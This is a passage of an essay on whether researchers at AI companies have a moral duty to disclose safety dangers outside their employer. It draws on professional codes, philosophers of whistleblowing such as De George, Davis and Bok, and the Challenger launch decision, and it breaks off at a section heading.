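# Whether AI researchers have an ethical duty to disclose safety concerns about their own developers

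## The scientist's duty to the public

Many scientists, and the societies that represent them, hold that scientists who discover a danger to the public in their work ought to warn people about it. No general law requires them to, but ethicists consider the warning part of the social responsibility of scientists, the idea that scientists have a duty to society to take care over the effects of their work. This duty is awkward for researchers at AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta), because most of the dangers they find are in their own employer's products, and the employer owns most of the evidence.

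Suppose a researcher at an AI company tests an unreleased model and finds that it gives workable help with attacks on electricity networks, and that the safeguards against such use often fail. She tells her manager. The executives hear of it, disagree with her about how serious it is, and keep to the release date. They have broken no law. Nobody outside the company knows about the problem, and her contract forbids her to disclose what she learns at work. Does she have a duty to tell someone outside the company anyway?

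A duty to disclose here means a moral obligation to tell people outside one's organisation about a serious danger one has learned of through one's work. The researcher made an internal disclosure when she went to her manager. Internal disclosure means raising a concern with managers or the board, while external disclosure means telling a regulator, the press, the public, or an outside evaluator. An outside evaluator is an independent body, such as METR, that a developer allows to test its models or examine its safety practices. A whistleblower is a present or former member of an organisation who discloses wrongdoing or danger there to someone able to act on it. Because the definition includes danger as well as wrongdoing, the researcher could be a whistleblower even though her employer has done nothing illegal.

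Two kinds of contract term restrict what she can say. A confidentiality agreement forbids an employee to reveal the company's non-public information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even criticism that reveals nothing secret. If she has signed only a confidentiality agreement, she can resign and announce that she thinks the company careless, so long as she gives no inside details. If she has also signed a non-disparagement agreement, she cannot say even that. Confidentiality has a respectable purpose, since companies have trade secrets to protect and, in her case, a full public account of how the safeguards fail would help attackers. A promise never to criticise is harder to justify on safety grounds.

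Her position also mixes several kinds of obligation that people often run together:

- A moral duty holds whether or not anyone has written it down, and the only penalty for breach is blame, from others or from one's own conscience.
- A professional rule is a standard that a society sets for its members, and the society can discipline members who break it.
- A contractual promise binds her because she agreed to it. Her employer can sue her for breaking it.
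- A legal obligation comes from a statute or a court, and binds her whether she agreed or not.

A court may enforce a researcher's promise of silence to her company, except where a whistleblower statute overrides it, but no court will order her to volunteer a warning. The promise also has some moral weight, since people should generally keep their word. Anyone who defends a duty to disclose therefore has to show where that duty comes from and why it is strong enough to outweigh a promise she made freely.

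### The bargain between science and society

One long-standing answer is the social contract for science, a supposed bargain in which the public gives scientists money and freedom in return for public benefit and candour. There was never a formal agreement, but people use the idea to argue about what each side may fairly expect of the other.

Accounts of the bargain usually start with Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed the United States government's wartime research agency, though he did not use the phrase. In November 1944 President Roosevelt asked him how the country could use the lessons of wartime research in peacetime. Bush (1945) answered in *Science—the Endless Frontier* that government should pay for basic research, which adds to knowledge without an immediate practical aim. Industry and government laboratories mostly applied existing knowledge. Between 1930 and 1940 their combined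 research spending rose from $140 million to $309 million, while spending by colleges and universities, where most basic research took place, rose only from $20 million to $31 million. In medicine, private gifts and endowment income were shrinking as costs rose.

Under Bush's bargain, the public would give scientists steady money and a good deal of trust. He wanted a new federal agency to fund research but to leave "internal control of policy, personnel, and the method and scope of research" to the universities and institutes doing the work. Scientists would choose their own subjects. In return, the country would get new treatments, new industries and jobs, and better weapons. The agency would answer to the President and, through him, to Congress. Five years later, Congress created the National Science Foundation, a narrower body than Bush had proposed.

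Bush's summary of the report calls for openness but contains no duty to warn. Under the heading "The Lid Must Be Lifted," he urged that most wartime findings be made public as soon as the enemy could no longer use them. His reasons were that industry could use the findings and colleges could teach them. He wanted a board of Army, Navy and civilian scientific members, rather than individual scientists, to choose what to release. He also assumed that military research would stay secret in peacetime.

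Half a century later, the marine ecologist Jane Lubchenco restated the bargain in an address as president of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). Lubchenco (1998), in *Entering the Century of the Environment*, called for a new contract under which all scientists would, "in exchange for public funding", devote their energies to the most pressing problems of the day, in proportion to their importance. This asks more of scientists than Bush did. He expected benefits to come from unforeseen directions if researchers followed their curiosity, whereas she wanted society's needs to shape what they worked on. She also wanted them to share what they found, which *Roles & Responsibilities of Scientists*, on her website, makes central to her idea of the contract. Two decades later, Lubchenco and Rapley (2020) reported in *Our Moment of Truth* that more environmental scientists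 were sharing their work widely.

A duty to share knowledge does not by itself amount to a duty to disclose an employer's secrets. A university ecologist who warns that a fishery is close to collapse usually reveals nothing that her university wanted to hide. The further argument needed to get from Lubchenco's contract to a duty to disclose is roughly that the public pays for work it cannot check for itself, and gives up much of its power to check by letting scientists run their own affairs. Candour about danger is part of what makes that freedom tolerable, because if scientists report the benefits and keep quiet about the dangers, the public carries risks it never had a chance to refuse.

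This argument seems sound for publicly funded scientists. But it rests on the funding, so it is unclear whether the bargain reaches someone whose salary, computers and data all come from a company. Another argument does not depend on who pays. A person who knows of a serious danger that others cannot see, and who can warn them without more hardship than she can bear, ought to do so because of what she knows. Company employees are often in this position. *Advice and Dissent* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974), a book on scientists in politics, quotes the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who wrote that corporate employees are among the first to know about the dumping of mercury or the hidden side effects of a drug, and "very often the last to speak out".

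### What the professional bodies wrote down

In *Scientific freedom and responsibility* (Edsall, 1975), an AAAS committee treated freedom and responsibility as inseparable. It traced scientists' responsibilities to their special knowledge, a basis that does not depend on funding. Forty years later, an AAAS report found "no consensus" on the content and scope of scientists' social responsibilities. The organisers of a conference session quoted this finding in AAAS's *Social Responsibility in Science From the Inside Out* (2017).

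*Marking Human Rights Day With a Focus on Scientific Freedom* (Rea, 2017) reproduces the association's 2017 statement in full. The statement, only a few sentences long, defines scientific responsibility as "the duty to conduct and apply science with integrity, in the interest of humanity", with stewardship of the environment and respect for human rights. It places open communication under scientific freedom instead, so it permits scientists to speak but does not oblige them to. Jay Aronson, a member of the committee that drafted the statement, described it as aspirational. In a companion article he went a little further and advised scientists to read restrictions that impinge on human rights as narrowly as possible and to resist them "when feasible".

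The code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society for computing professionals, is much more specific and the closest to the work of AI researchers. Under principle 1.2, ACM (2018) gives every computing professional an "obligation to report any signs of system risks that might result in harm". If leaders then fail to act, "it may be necessary to 'blow the whistle'". ACM also warns that careless reporting can itself do harm, so professionals should first assess the situation carefully. The obligation now covers any risk of harm, whereas an earlier version of the code limited it to dangers that might cause "serious personal or social damage". In principle 2.5, ACM asks for "extraordinary care" with machine learning in particular, the technique behind current AI models, and requires professionals to report "to appropriate parties" any issue that might result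 in major risk.

Under Principle 1.7, by contrast, professionals should protect confidential information, including trade secrets and research data, unless it is evidence of a violation of the law, of the organisation's own rules, or of the code. Danger alone is not an exception. The researcher in the example has no evidence of a crime, but she fits the exception if the release breaches a written company safety policy. Otherwise she has to argue that executives who release a model after such a warning have violated the code, perhaps its instruction to avoid harm. That reading is plausible, but it depends on her own judgement of a risk that her superiors dispute, and executives who are not ACM members could reply that they never accepted the code. Even when an exception applies, she may disclose only to "appropriate authorities". ACM does not define this phrase, which surely covers regulators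 but probably not newspapers.

Principle 2.3 provides another route by requiring professionals to follow their organisation's policies "unless there is a compelling ethical justification to do otherwise". They should consider challenging a bad rule through existing channels before breaking it, and must accept responsibility for the consequences if they do break it. ACM also states in the preamble that the public good is the paramount consideration. Together, the principles permit external disclosure in a grave case and come close to requiring it, but they leave the individual to decide and to bear the personal consequences.

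Two engineering codes have firmer wording. Members of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) undertake to "disclose promptly" factors that might endanger the public or the environment. The code makes this an obligation, with no exception for employers' secrets, but it doesn't specify whom to tell, so a member who has told her manager could claim to have complied. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which represents licensed engineers in the United States, names whom to tell. When someone overrules an engineer's judgement in circumstances that endanger life or property, the engineer "shall" notify the employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate". NSPE's confidentiality rule makes an exception for any disclosure the code requires. The duty to notify applies only in narrow circumstances, but the researcher's case would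 meet them, and of the four bodies NSPE gives her the clearest instruction to report outside her employer.

### What happens to a member who stays silent

AAAS attaches no penalty to its statement and relies instead on an annual prize for Scientific Freedom and Responsibility. According to AAAS's *About the Award*, the actions that can earn the prize include protecting the public's health, safety or welfare, and drawing public attention to the effects of technology.

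ACM can do more. As of 2022, its published procedures for enforcing the code listed penalties ranging from a letter of admonishment, through bans on attending its conferences or publishing in its journals, to suspension and expulsion. If a member contests the finding, ACM's governing council holds a full hearing, and three-quarters of all council members must agree before a penalty takes effect. Appeals once went to the president but now go to a separate ACM committee.

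ACM's enforcement procedures seem unlikely to work against a member who stays silent. Someone has to file a complaint, normally within 180 days of the violation, and must know that the member saw a danger and said nothing. Outsiders will rarely know this until the danger has come out some other way. The proceedings are confidential, so a complaint would not itself alert the public. The officers in charge also have discretion to decline any complaint, particularly where another organisation has a greater interest in the matter. The procedures treat retaliation against a person who reports a violation in good faith as inconsistent with the code, but that gives ACM no power over an employer.

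For an AI researcher, the most serious of these penalties is losing a membership that her job does not depend on, though a publication ban could hurt someone who hopes to return to a university. IEEE can likewise censure, suspend or expel a member but cannot stop her working. NSPE's own discipline also ends at membership, but its members hold licences from state boards, which can suspend or revoke them under rules that often resemble NSPE's code. That is a serious threat to an engineer who signs off bridges. But companies do not need a licensed engineer to train or release an AI model, and few of the people who do this work have a licence.

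## Whether the duty binds researchers paid by private companies

The bargain between science and society looks weaker from inside an AI developer, where investors and customers pay the wages. A researcher there could reject the duty with a short argument:

1. Scientists owe the public warnings only in return for public support.
2. Private money, not public money, supports AI developers.
3. So researchers at AI developers owe the public no warnings.

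The argument assumes that scientists owe warnings only as repayment. Otherwise, a researcher might owe warnings for some other reason, and the source of her salary wouldn't settle whether she does. This assumption is the weakest part of the argument, but the claim about private money is also less true than it looks.

### How much the public has paid

Most of what AI developers spend today is private money. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023) that United States agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, while companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion. These figures compare one country's civilian budget with a global industry's spending, but companies would still be far ahead in a fairer comparison.

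The public contributed mostly earlier, by funding training and basic research. In 2024, a National Science Foundation graduate fellowship paid $37,000 a year to the student and $16,000 a year to the university for three years, a total of $159,000. Professors' federal grants pay many other students. Ahmed and colleagues found that about 21% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2004, and nearly 70% in 2020. Their figures don't include who paid for the graduates' studies, so we can't calculate how much public money went into training the people companies hired, but it was probably a lot.

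The research itself has a similar history. The US Air Force and the National Science Foundation supported early work by Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton on reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward that developers now use to shape how their models behave.

Some public support continues after the researcher joins the company. Under one method of calculating the federal research tax credit, a company can claim 20% of its qualifying research spending above a base amount, and researchers' wages count as qualifying spending. A company with no tax to pay gets nothing that year, though it can carry the credit forward. The US Defense Department also awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in 2025. These contracts are weaker evidence of a debt, because the government was buying something. Companies also provide some of the help with computing.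 OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that contributed resources to a National Science Foundation programme for academic AI researchers, which began in January 2024.

The public also contributed training data. About 60% of the text OpenAI sampled to train GPT-3, the 2020 predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, came from a filtered copy of the public web, and another 3% came from Wikipedia. Members of the public produced this text, mostly without payment from OpenAI and without knowing what it would be used for, though taxpayers did not fund most of it.

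Private money funds the current work, but the public supplied much of the knowledge, training and text it depends on, so AI developers are not wholly private ventures. It is much less clear whether an individual researcher owes the public anything as a result.

### Whether a benefit nobody agreed to repay creates a debt

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that people who gain from others' cooperation under shared rules owe similar cooperation in return. Robert Nozick replied in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with an example in which your neighbours set up a public address system and assign each resident a day to run it. Nozick thought that even if you had enjoyed the broadcasts, you had no obligation to give up a day when your turn came, because people cannot put you in debt by giving you things you never asked for.

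An AI researcher differs a little from Nozick's listener because she applied for her fellowship and could have turned it down. The tax credit goes to her employer, and she may not know it exists. If anything creates a personal debt, it is the fellowship, but its terms did not include a lifelong promise to warn the public about her future employers. Funders can attach conditions to their money openly, as the US government did with gene research in the 1970s. If they didn't, it seems unfair to add one twenty years later.

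It is also unclear why she should repay in warnings. She pays taxes, and she may have published work that others use freely.

Public support cannot be the main reason an individual researcher should disclose a danger. If two researchers found the same dangerous flaw in the same model, and one had held a public fellowship while the other had been supported by their parents, it would be odd to say that only the first ought to warn anyone. Both know the same things, and the same people are at risk. Public support may still add some weight to a duty to disclose, and it gives the public a reasonable complaint against a company that takes its help and hides the dangers.

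In a newer version of the bargain, scientists take on social responsibility in return for freedom rather than money. The philosopher Heather Douglas (2021), in *Scientific freedom and social responsibility*, observes that recent statements of scientists' duties tie social responsibility to the freedom to pursue research, whereas the dominant views of the later twentieth century set the two against each other. This fits university professors well but company staff less well, since managers decide what staff study and whether they may publish it. If responsibility follows freedom, executives bear a large share of it at an AI developer.

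### Bridgman's objection

The question of whether private employment releases scientists from a special duty assumes that they have one. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1946, denied that they did. In October 1945, two months after the bombing of Hiroshima, *Prof Bridgman Asks Agreement on Bomb* (1945) quoted him as placing responsibility for the weapon on "the government and people who called for its creation, not upon the scientist".

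He developed the point in a 1947 essay, "Scientists and Social Responsibility". He argued that understanding nature takes everything a person has, so a scientist "can dare to accept no handicaps". He considered pressure to take responsibility for the consequences of discoveries one such handicap, and saw it as a threat to the intellectual freedom that science requires.

Jalloh (2024), in *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science*, reports that Douglas found two versions of Bridgman's argument. In the stronger version, knowledge is worth pursuing whatever the consequences. In the weaker one, knowledge is valuable enough that society should not hold scientists responsible for the results of their work, because doing so would stop science from working properly. Jalloh defends a third reading, in which only the values of science itself count when someone is acting as a scientist. Moral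 and political values still matter to the same person as a citizen, and she may let them override her scientific work.

Jalloh's reading fits how Bridgman behaved. He volunteered for the Manhattan Project and measured how uranium and plutonium respond to high pressure. In 1946, before nuclear tests at Bikini Atoll, he wrote to the physicist Hans Bethe about the remote possibility that the bomb would make the ocean explode. He feared that the public might later learn that scientists had allowed a huge gamble "without doing everything in their power to safeguard all possibilities", and suppress scientific freedom in response. In 1955 he signed the Russell–Einstein manifesto, which urged peace in response to the hydrogen bomb. Even in the 1945 report he argued against withholding knowledge of the bomb, because he thought secrecy bred ill will between nations.

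The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* reprinted Bridgman's essay in March 1948 with comments by other scientists, including the physicists I. I. Rabi and Lee DuBridge. According to Jalloh, some of the commentators held that scientists could weigh the consequences of their work voluntarily or as citizens. This answers Bridgman's worry about outside pressure, but it gives scientists no more responsibility than any other well-informed citizen.

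The same issue carried a lecture by J. Robert Oppenheimer, a former student of Bridgman's who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory. In *Physics in the Contemporary World*, Oppenheimer (1948) said that physicists felt "a peculiarly intimate responsibility" for atomic weapons. But he thought that no scientist can tell what her research will eventually do for other people, and that efforts to take responsibility for it had been ineffective and would remain so. At worst, he thought, these efforts gave scientists an excuse to meddle in subjects they had not troubled to learn. He held that scientists' true responsibility was to the integrity of their science and, at least collectively, to communicating the truths they found.

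Douglas (2003), in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, gives the fullest reply to Bridgman. She separates the general responsibilities everyone has from the role responsibilities that come with a particular position. A role usually adds duties. Parents, for example, owe their children special care on top of what they owe everyone. Occasionally a role removes a duty. A defence lawyer need not report a client's past crimes, though the rest of us should report such crimes if we learn of them. But this exemption is acceptable only because the justice system gives other people the job of uncovering crime.

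Science has no comparable arrangement. To create one, somebody would have to follow every project closely enough to understand its risks at each step, and have the power to change the scientists' work. Scientists would then lose the autonomy Bridgman wanted to protect. Douglas concludes that they can either carry the ordinary responsibilities themselves or hand them over along with control of their work. She also rejects the idea that knowledge outranks every other value, because if it did, we would let scientists test chemicals on our children.

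Douglas was not writing about company employees, but reversing her argument would partly excuse them. AI researchers have already handed much of their autonomy to managers, and some of the responsibility went with it. A researcher who reports a flaw to someone with the authority to fix it has done much of what she ought to do. But the lawyer's exemption depends on other people whose job is to find the truth, and executives with a release date to meet do not obviously fill that role. An outside evaluator or a regulator with full access to the model might come closer. Researchers can reasonably leave more to such checks as they improve.

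Bridgman's argument is also much weaker against a duty to disclose. He was defending a scientist's freedom to investigate anything, and a duty to warn the public does not stop anyone from investigating. Company secrecy is arguably the greater threat to science as he understood it, and Douglas notes that business interests were already challenging the expectation that scientists share important results.

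### Reasons that do not depend on who pays

The most direct reason for the duty is that the researcher helped to create the danger. Douglas takes her account of unintended harm from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. A person is reckless if she knowingly creates an unreasonable risk, and negligent if she creates one unknowingly but should have known. Burning the brush off a dry field is negligent if you don't think about how the fire might spread, and reckless if you know it may spread and light it anyway. Either way, you are to blame if it burns your neighbour's barn, even if you didn't mean it to.

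An engineer who trains a model and ignores signs of danger is in much the same position as the person with the field. Once a colleague shows her that the safeguards fail, she can no longer claim not to know, and carrying on as before starts to look reckless. This doesn't yet give her a duty to disclose. She might persuade the company to fix the model, or she might resign. But if the company releases the model unchanged, her resignation does nothing about the risk she has already helped to create, and a warning might. (Theories of whistleblowing based on complicity start from a similar thought.)

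Another reason is that everyone has a duty to prevent serious harm, and her special knowledge lets her act on it. Someone who smells gas in a stairwell ought to tell the residents, even if she had nothing to do with the leak. Special knowledge matters because it determines who can give the warning. Douglas gives the example of the first atomic test. Beforehand, the physicists wondered whether the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone on earth. Bethe worked on the problem and concluded that it could not happen. Nobody outside the project could have raised or answered the question. Douglas says that scientists have the same responsibility as everybody else, and that their power makes it more urgent but does not create it.

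People have long objected that scientists abuse this kind of standing. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Scientists in Public Affairs* describes the complaint that they were "pulling rank" by claiming extraordinary authority on social questions because of their part in the research. The complaint is fair when a physicist lectures the public on foreign policy, but much weaker when a researcher reports that a safeguard failed in 40 of 100 tests. She can let others decide whether that failure rate is acceptable, provided they know about it. Oppenheimer's point that scientists cannot foresee the results of their work is similarly strong for basic physics but weak for someone who has just tested a nearly finished product.

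A more practical difficulty is that if fifty people at a company know about the flaw, each can hope that one of the others will speak. Politi (2024), in *The collective responsibilities of science*, notes that scientists' various responsibilities may leave them without guidance on which to put first, and spreading the responsibility across a group can make this worse. The most sensible answer seems to be that each of the fifty has the duty until one has given an adequate warning. They could also act together, which would lower the risk to each and make the warning more credible.

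The last reason is professional membership, since AI researchers at companies belong to much the same scientific community as those at universities. Shevlane, in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a thesis on how AI researchers share their work, points out that authors at the main AI conferences do not have to work at a university, and that peer reviewers judge papers on scientific merit. A company scientist who accepts the standing that publication brings can hardly claim that the norms of science don't apply to her work for the company. But those norms mostly concern honest reporting and open results. They may also fit product engineering poorly, which is much of what AI developers do. Sample (2022), in *Science, responsibility, and the philosophical imagination*, argues that even Douglas's work contains an implicit ideal of science as primarily a way of producing knowledge. The codes of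 professional societies go further than the norms of science, but they apply only to people who join.

### Whom each reason binds

The reasons overlap for a safety researcher who tested the model herself, and come apart for other people.

| Reason | Binds most clearly | Binds least | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaying public support | Anyone who accepted public money for training | Someone who paid privately | Little alone; adds weight to the other reasons |
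| Helping to create the danger | Engineers who built the model; staff who approved its release | A contractor who worked on something else | Reduce the risk, or warn the people exposed to it |
| Ordinary duty to prevent harm | Whoever has seen the evidence, in any job | Staff who have heard only rumours | Warn someone able to act, if the cost is bearable and nobody else has |
| Membership of a profession | Members of a society whose code covers the case | Staff who joined none | Follow the code's rules on reporting |

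An engineer may know less about a model's dangers than the safety team does, even if she did more than anyone to create them. Her duty begins with learning what those dangers are. Feinberg counts "willful blindness" as a form of negligence, so the engineer cannot escape this duty by avoiding meetings where people discuss test results.

Contractors vary the most in how much they know. One hired to attack a model and report its weaknesses may know as much as any employee. Another, paid by an intermediary to rate the model's answers, may see a few alarming examples without knowing whether the company has already dealt with them. The rater probably does enough by reporting what she saw, if there is anyone to report it to. Contractors can also lose their work with little notice, which matters because the duty to prevent harm depends partly on what a person would lose by acting on it.

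Leaving the company doesn't change the fact that a researcher helped create a danger, or that she knows about it. She has less to lose in some respects than a current employee, since she can't be dismissed. But her knowledge goes out of date. If she left a year ago, the company may have fixed the flaw, so she ought to say when she last saw the evidence. Any confidentiality agreement she signed also still has moral weight. After Bridgman did confidential research for the US Navy in the First World War, an officer asked him to take an oath of secrecy. He replied that the pledge he had already signed while in the Navy's service should be enough, and that the Navy should have asked for any further guarantee before he started work. His complaint seems right, because an employer has a much better claim to a promise it obtained openly at the start than to one it demands when someone leaves.

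None of these reasons requires a researcher to publish everything she knows. If she wants to prevent harm, she should give people enough information to act on and leave out details that would help an attacker.

### When the company has made promises

AI developers have also made public promises. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised to set limits on the risk they would accept and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk within those limits.

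An employee who had no part in making these promises has not promised anything herself, and she does not take on a personal duty to humanity just because her employer's charter mentions one. But legislators may hold back from regulating, and customers may buy the product, because they believe the company will stop at the limit it announced. If she knows the company has gone past that limit, her silence leaves them relying on something she knows is false. And if she wrote or signed the safety assessment the company published, the false statement is partly hers and she ought to help correct it.

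A specific promise also weakens the company's claim to confidentiality. The company can reasonably expect staff to protect its trade secrets, but it has little basis for insisting that they hide a broken promise when it asked the public to trust its word. This argument is strongest when the promise is precise, because an employee can check whether the company has released a model above a stated level of risk, while almost any conduct is compatible with a promise to benefit humanity.

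Companies can withdraw promises, however, and some never make any. If promises were the main source of the duty, researchers at the least careful developer would have the weakest duty to disclose, even though the people its model might harm would be in just as much danger and the researchers would know just as much about it.

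## When a researcher should take a concern outside the company

A researcher may accept that she owes people a warning and still not know when telling her manager stops being enough. Richard De George, an American philosopher of business, gave the best-known answer in the early 1980s. He was writing about the engineers behind the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. In his view, an employee may go outside the firm if she meets three conditions:

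1. The firm's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public, including the people who use the product.
2. She has reported the threat to her immediate supervisor and made her moral concern known.
3. If the supervisor did nothing effective, she has exhausted the firm's internal procedures, up to the board of directors if necessary and possible.

She has a duty to go outside only if she meets two more:

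4. She has, or can get, documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right and that the danger is serious and likely.
5. She has good reason to believe that going public will bring about the necessary changes, and the chance of success is worth the risk to her.

Someone who meets only the first three of De George's conditions may speak out, but does nothing wrong by staying silent. The reasoning starts from the ordinary duty to prevent serious harm, which Ethics Sage's *When Should You Blow the Whistle* limits to harm a person can prevent without much sacrifice. Going outside the company usually requires a large sacrifice, so De George calls it a duty only when the person has good evidence and a good chance of success.

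Critics find both extra conditions too strict. The documents usually belong to the employer, and an employee who copies them may break her contract or the law. Staff with the least access to documents would have the weakest duty, even if they knew what was going on. With a new technology, the evidence that would convince an impartial observer that harm is likely may not exist until someone has been hurt.

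De George's demand for likely success has the stranger result that the worse a company behaves, the less its staff have to do. If a company has a record of ignoring warnings and sitting out bad publicity, its employees have good reason to expect failure. De George could reply that a person who gives up her career for nothing has helped nobody, and that he doesn't forbid anyone to try. That is fair when failure is certain, but a one-in-ten chance of preventing fifty deaths is surely worth a good deal of trouble. The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* adds that De George does not account for the moral courage his guidelines require.

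### Complicity, loyalty and accountability

In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), the philosopher Michael Davis rejected the whole approach. He argued that the standard theory, roughly De George's, does not fit what we know about real whistleblowers. They usually suffer greatly for speaking, they often reveal wrongs that injured nobody, and they rarely prevent the harm they warn about. Under a theory that requires people to speak only when they can prevent harm at modest personal sacrifice, most of them would have had no duty to do so.

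Davis thought the duty came from avoiding complicity. It applies to what an employee learns through her work for an organisation she joined voluntarily. She must reveal what she knows if she believes, correctly and with justification, that the organisation is doing something seriously wrong and that her own work will contribute to the wrong unless she speaks publicly. She doesn't need to expect success, and nobody needs to be in physical danger. A colleague whose work contributes nothing to the wrong has no duty under this theory, even if she knows just as much.

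Sissela Bok's *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibilities* (1980) focuses more on how people should disclose, and gives no clear threshold at which disclosure becomes a duty. Bok described whistleblowers as people who sound an alarm from within the organisation where they work. In her account, whistleblowing is dissent, so the whistleblower should get her facts right and make sure they concern the public. It is also a breach of loyalty, so she should try less damaging routes first. And it is an accusation, often against people she knows, so she should be specific and fair, and should raise a present danger rather than an old grievance.

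In *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?* (2018), the political philosophers Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola argued that whistleblowing as an individual act of dissent can be praiseworthy but is not a duty. It becomes a duty when it is part of how an organisation accounts for itself to the public. In *Whistleblowing, or the resistance to institutional wrongdoing from within*, they argued that people who hold positions in an institution share responsibility for examining it and correcting its faults, which makes reporting a danger a routine part of the job.

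*Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption*, a reply to a related book by Ceva, objects that disclosure should remain a last resort and points out that people at different levels of a hierarchy have different power to correct problems. This difference matters at an AI developer, where a few executives decide on a release that hundreds of people work on. The theory also fits public bodies best, since a private company has less obligation to explain its actions to outsiders unless it has promised to.

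### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger disaster is a hard case for all four accounts. Morton Thiokol, a private contractor, built the shuttle's booster rockets for NASA, so it paid its engineers largely with public money. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, was a leading expert on O-rings, the rubber seals that stop hot gas from escaping through a booster's joints. *Roger Boisjoly and the Challenger Disaster* (Boisjoly, Curtis and Mellican, 2020), whose first author is Russell Boisjoly, a professor of finance, gives the fullest description of what Roger knew.

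In January 1985, Roger Boisjoly inspected boosters from a shuttle launch during which the seals were at about 53°F. Hot gas had leaked past two of the main seals and blackened the grease behind them. In later bench tests, a seal lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds at 75°F and for ten minutes at 50°F. In July he wrote to Thiokol's vice president of engineering that a failure would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". The company set up a team of five full-time engineers, out of the 2,500 who worked on the shuttle. That October, NASA let him describe the joint to about 130 experts at a conference and ask for suggestions, but told him not to say how urgent the problem was.

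On 27 January 1986, forecasters predicted an overnight low of 18°F at the launch site. On a conference call with NASA that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching with the seals below 53°F, and their managers supported them. NASA's booster manager, Larry Mulloy, objected that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, so temperature might not be the cause. NASA staff repeatedly asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern. In *Telecon Meeting*, Boisjoly recalled replying that he couldn't, because he had already shown them all his data and had been trying to get more since October.

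Thiokol's managers then asked for five minutes to confer privately. They took about half an hour, according to Allan McDonald, who ran the company's booster motor project and whose testimony appears in the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*. During the break, a senior vice president told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four executives voted to launch, and the engineers had no vote. The call ended at 11 p.m. Late the next morning, Challenger exploded 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

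The engineers were worried, but none of them took their objection to anyone beyond Thiokol and the NASA staff they normally dealt with. On the morning of the launch, according to Michigan Public (2026), the Thiokol engineer Bob Ebeling beat his hands on his car's dashboard and said everyone was going to die. Another engineer, Brian Russell, testified that he had wondered whether he would have the courage to say no if asked. Boisjoly wrote on the Online Ethics Center's website that he was so upset he did not remember a NASA manager asking whether anyone had anything to add. Some members of the public later said that the engineers should have telephoned the launch director or the White House. "You just don't do that," McDonald replied in MPR News' *Letters helped Challenger shuttle engineer shed 30 years of guilt* (2016), adding that the launch director did not take outside calls.

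The engineers met De George's first two conditions, because the danger was serious and they had told their superiors. But they had not gone to Thiokol's chief executive or its board. If his third condition required that, they could not justifiably have called anyone else, because the shuttle would have flown before a board could meet. A manager could then block any warning by deciding late. De George avoids this result by including the words "and possible", since nobody has to use a channel that can't respond in time.

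The same rule had already caused harm earlier, when there was still plenty of time. Between July and January, Boisjoly always had one more internal step to try, so he could never say that he had exhausted the internal channels. His memo led to a team, the team's complaints led to a meeting, and the tests his group requested on 24 September were eventually scheduled for 15 January. It would be better to set a deadline for going outside by working backwards from the moment when the harm can no longer be stopped. If an outside body needs two weeks to look into a problem and act, an employee should go to it at least two weeks before that moment, even if her managers are still holding meetings.

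De George's demand for convincing evidence also looks harder to defend after Challenger. NASA normally made its contractors prove that a launch was safe, but the night before this one, its managers, and then Thiokol's, expected the engineers to prove that it was unsafe. Thiokol and NASA officials later defended the decision by saying the data were inconclusive, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Reassessment of Role*. De George's fourth condition places the same burden of proof on a would-be whistleblower. Hindsight makes the engineers' evidence look stronger than it was, and TU Delft's *The Challenger launch decision* rightly notes that nobody can claim absolute safety for space flight. But a seal had nearly failed at 53°F and the launch was planned at below 30°F, which was enough to justify asking someone senior to wait a day.

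It is harder to say whether a call would have worked. McDonald clearly thought it would not, but the Rogers Commission found that the officials who made the final decision did not know Thiokol's engineers still objected, and very probably would not have launched if they had known all the facts. The person to call was therefore a senior NASA official, not a journalist. An engineer in Utah at 11 p.m. could not have known how such a call would go, so De George would probably permit the call but not require it.

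Davis would be more likely to require it. Thiokol had recommended launching despite its own engineers' evidence, and Boisjoly's work had gone into the booster that was about to fly, so a poor chance of success would not excuse him. Bok's guidelines would allow a short, factual message that the engineers still disagreed, with no accusations. For Ceva and Bocchiola, the failure lies mainly with the officials whose job was to pass the objection upwards. Mulloy did not pass it on, because he considered it an issue for his own level. The textbook *Engineering Ethics* quotes the Commission's surprise that nobody had mentioned NASA's safety staff in many hours of testimony.

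The verdicts differ more over what Boisjoly did after the accident. He gave his memos to the Commission and contradicted his general manager's account of the first decision. Because the astronauts were already dead, Davis used the testimony to test his own theory. Boisjoly was on Thiokol's accident investigation team, so if he had kept quiet, his work would have helped the company give a misleading account. Defenders of De George can answer that an honest record protects future crews. This seems right, but it means stretching "serious harm" to cover damage that an inaccurate report might do years later.

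### An AI release with no law broken

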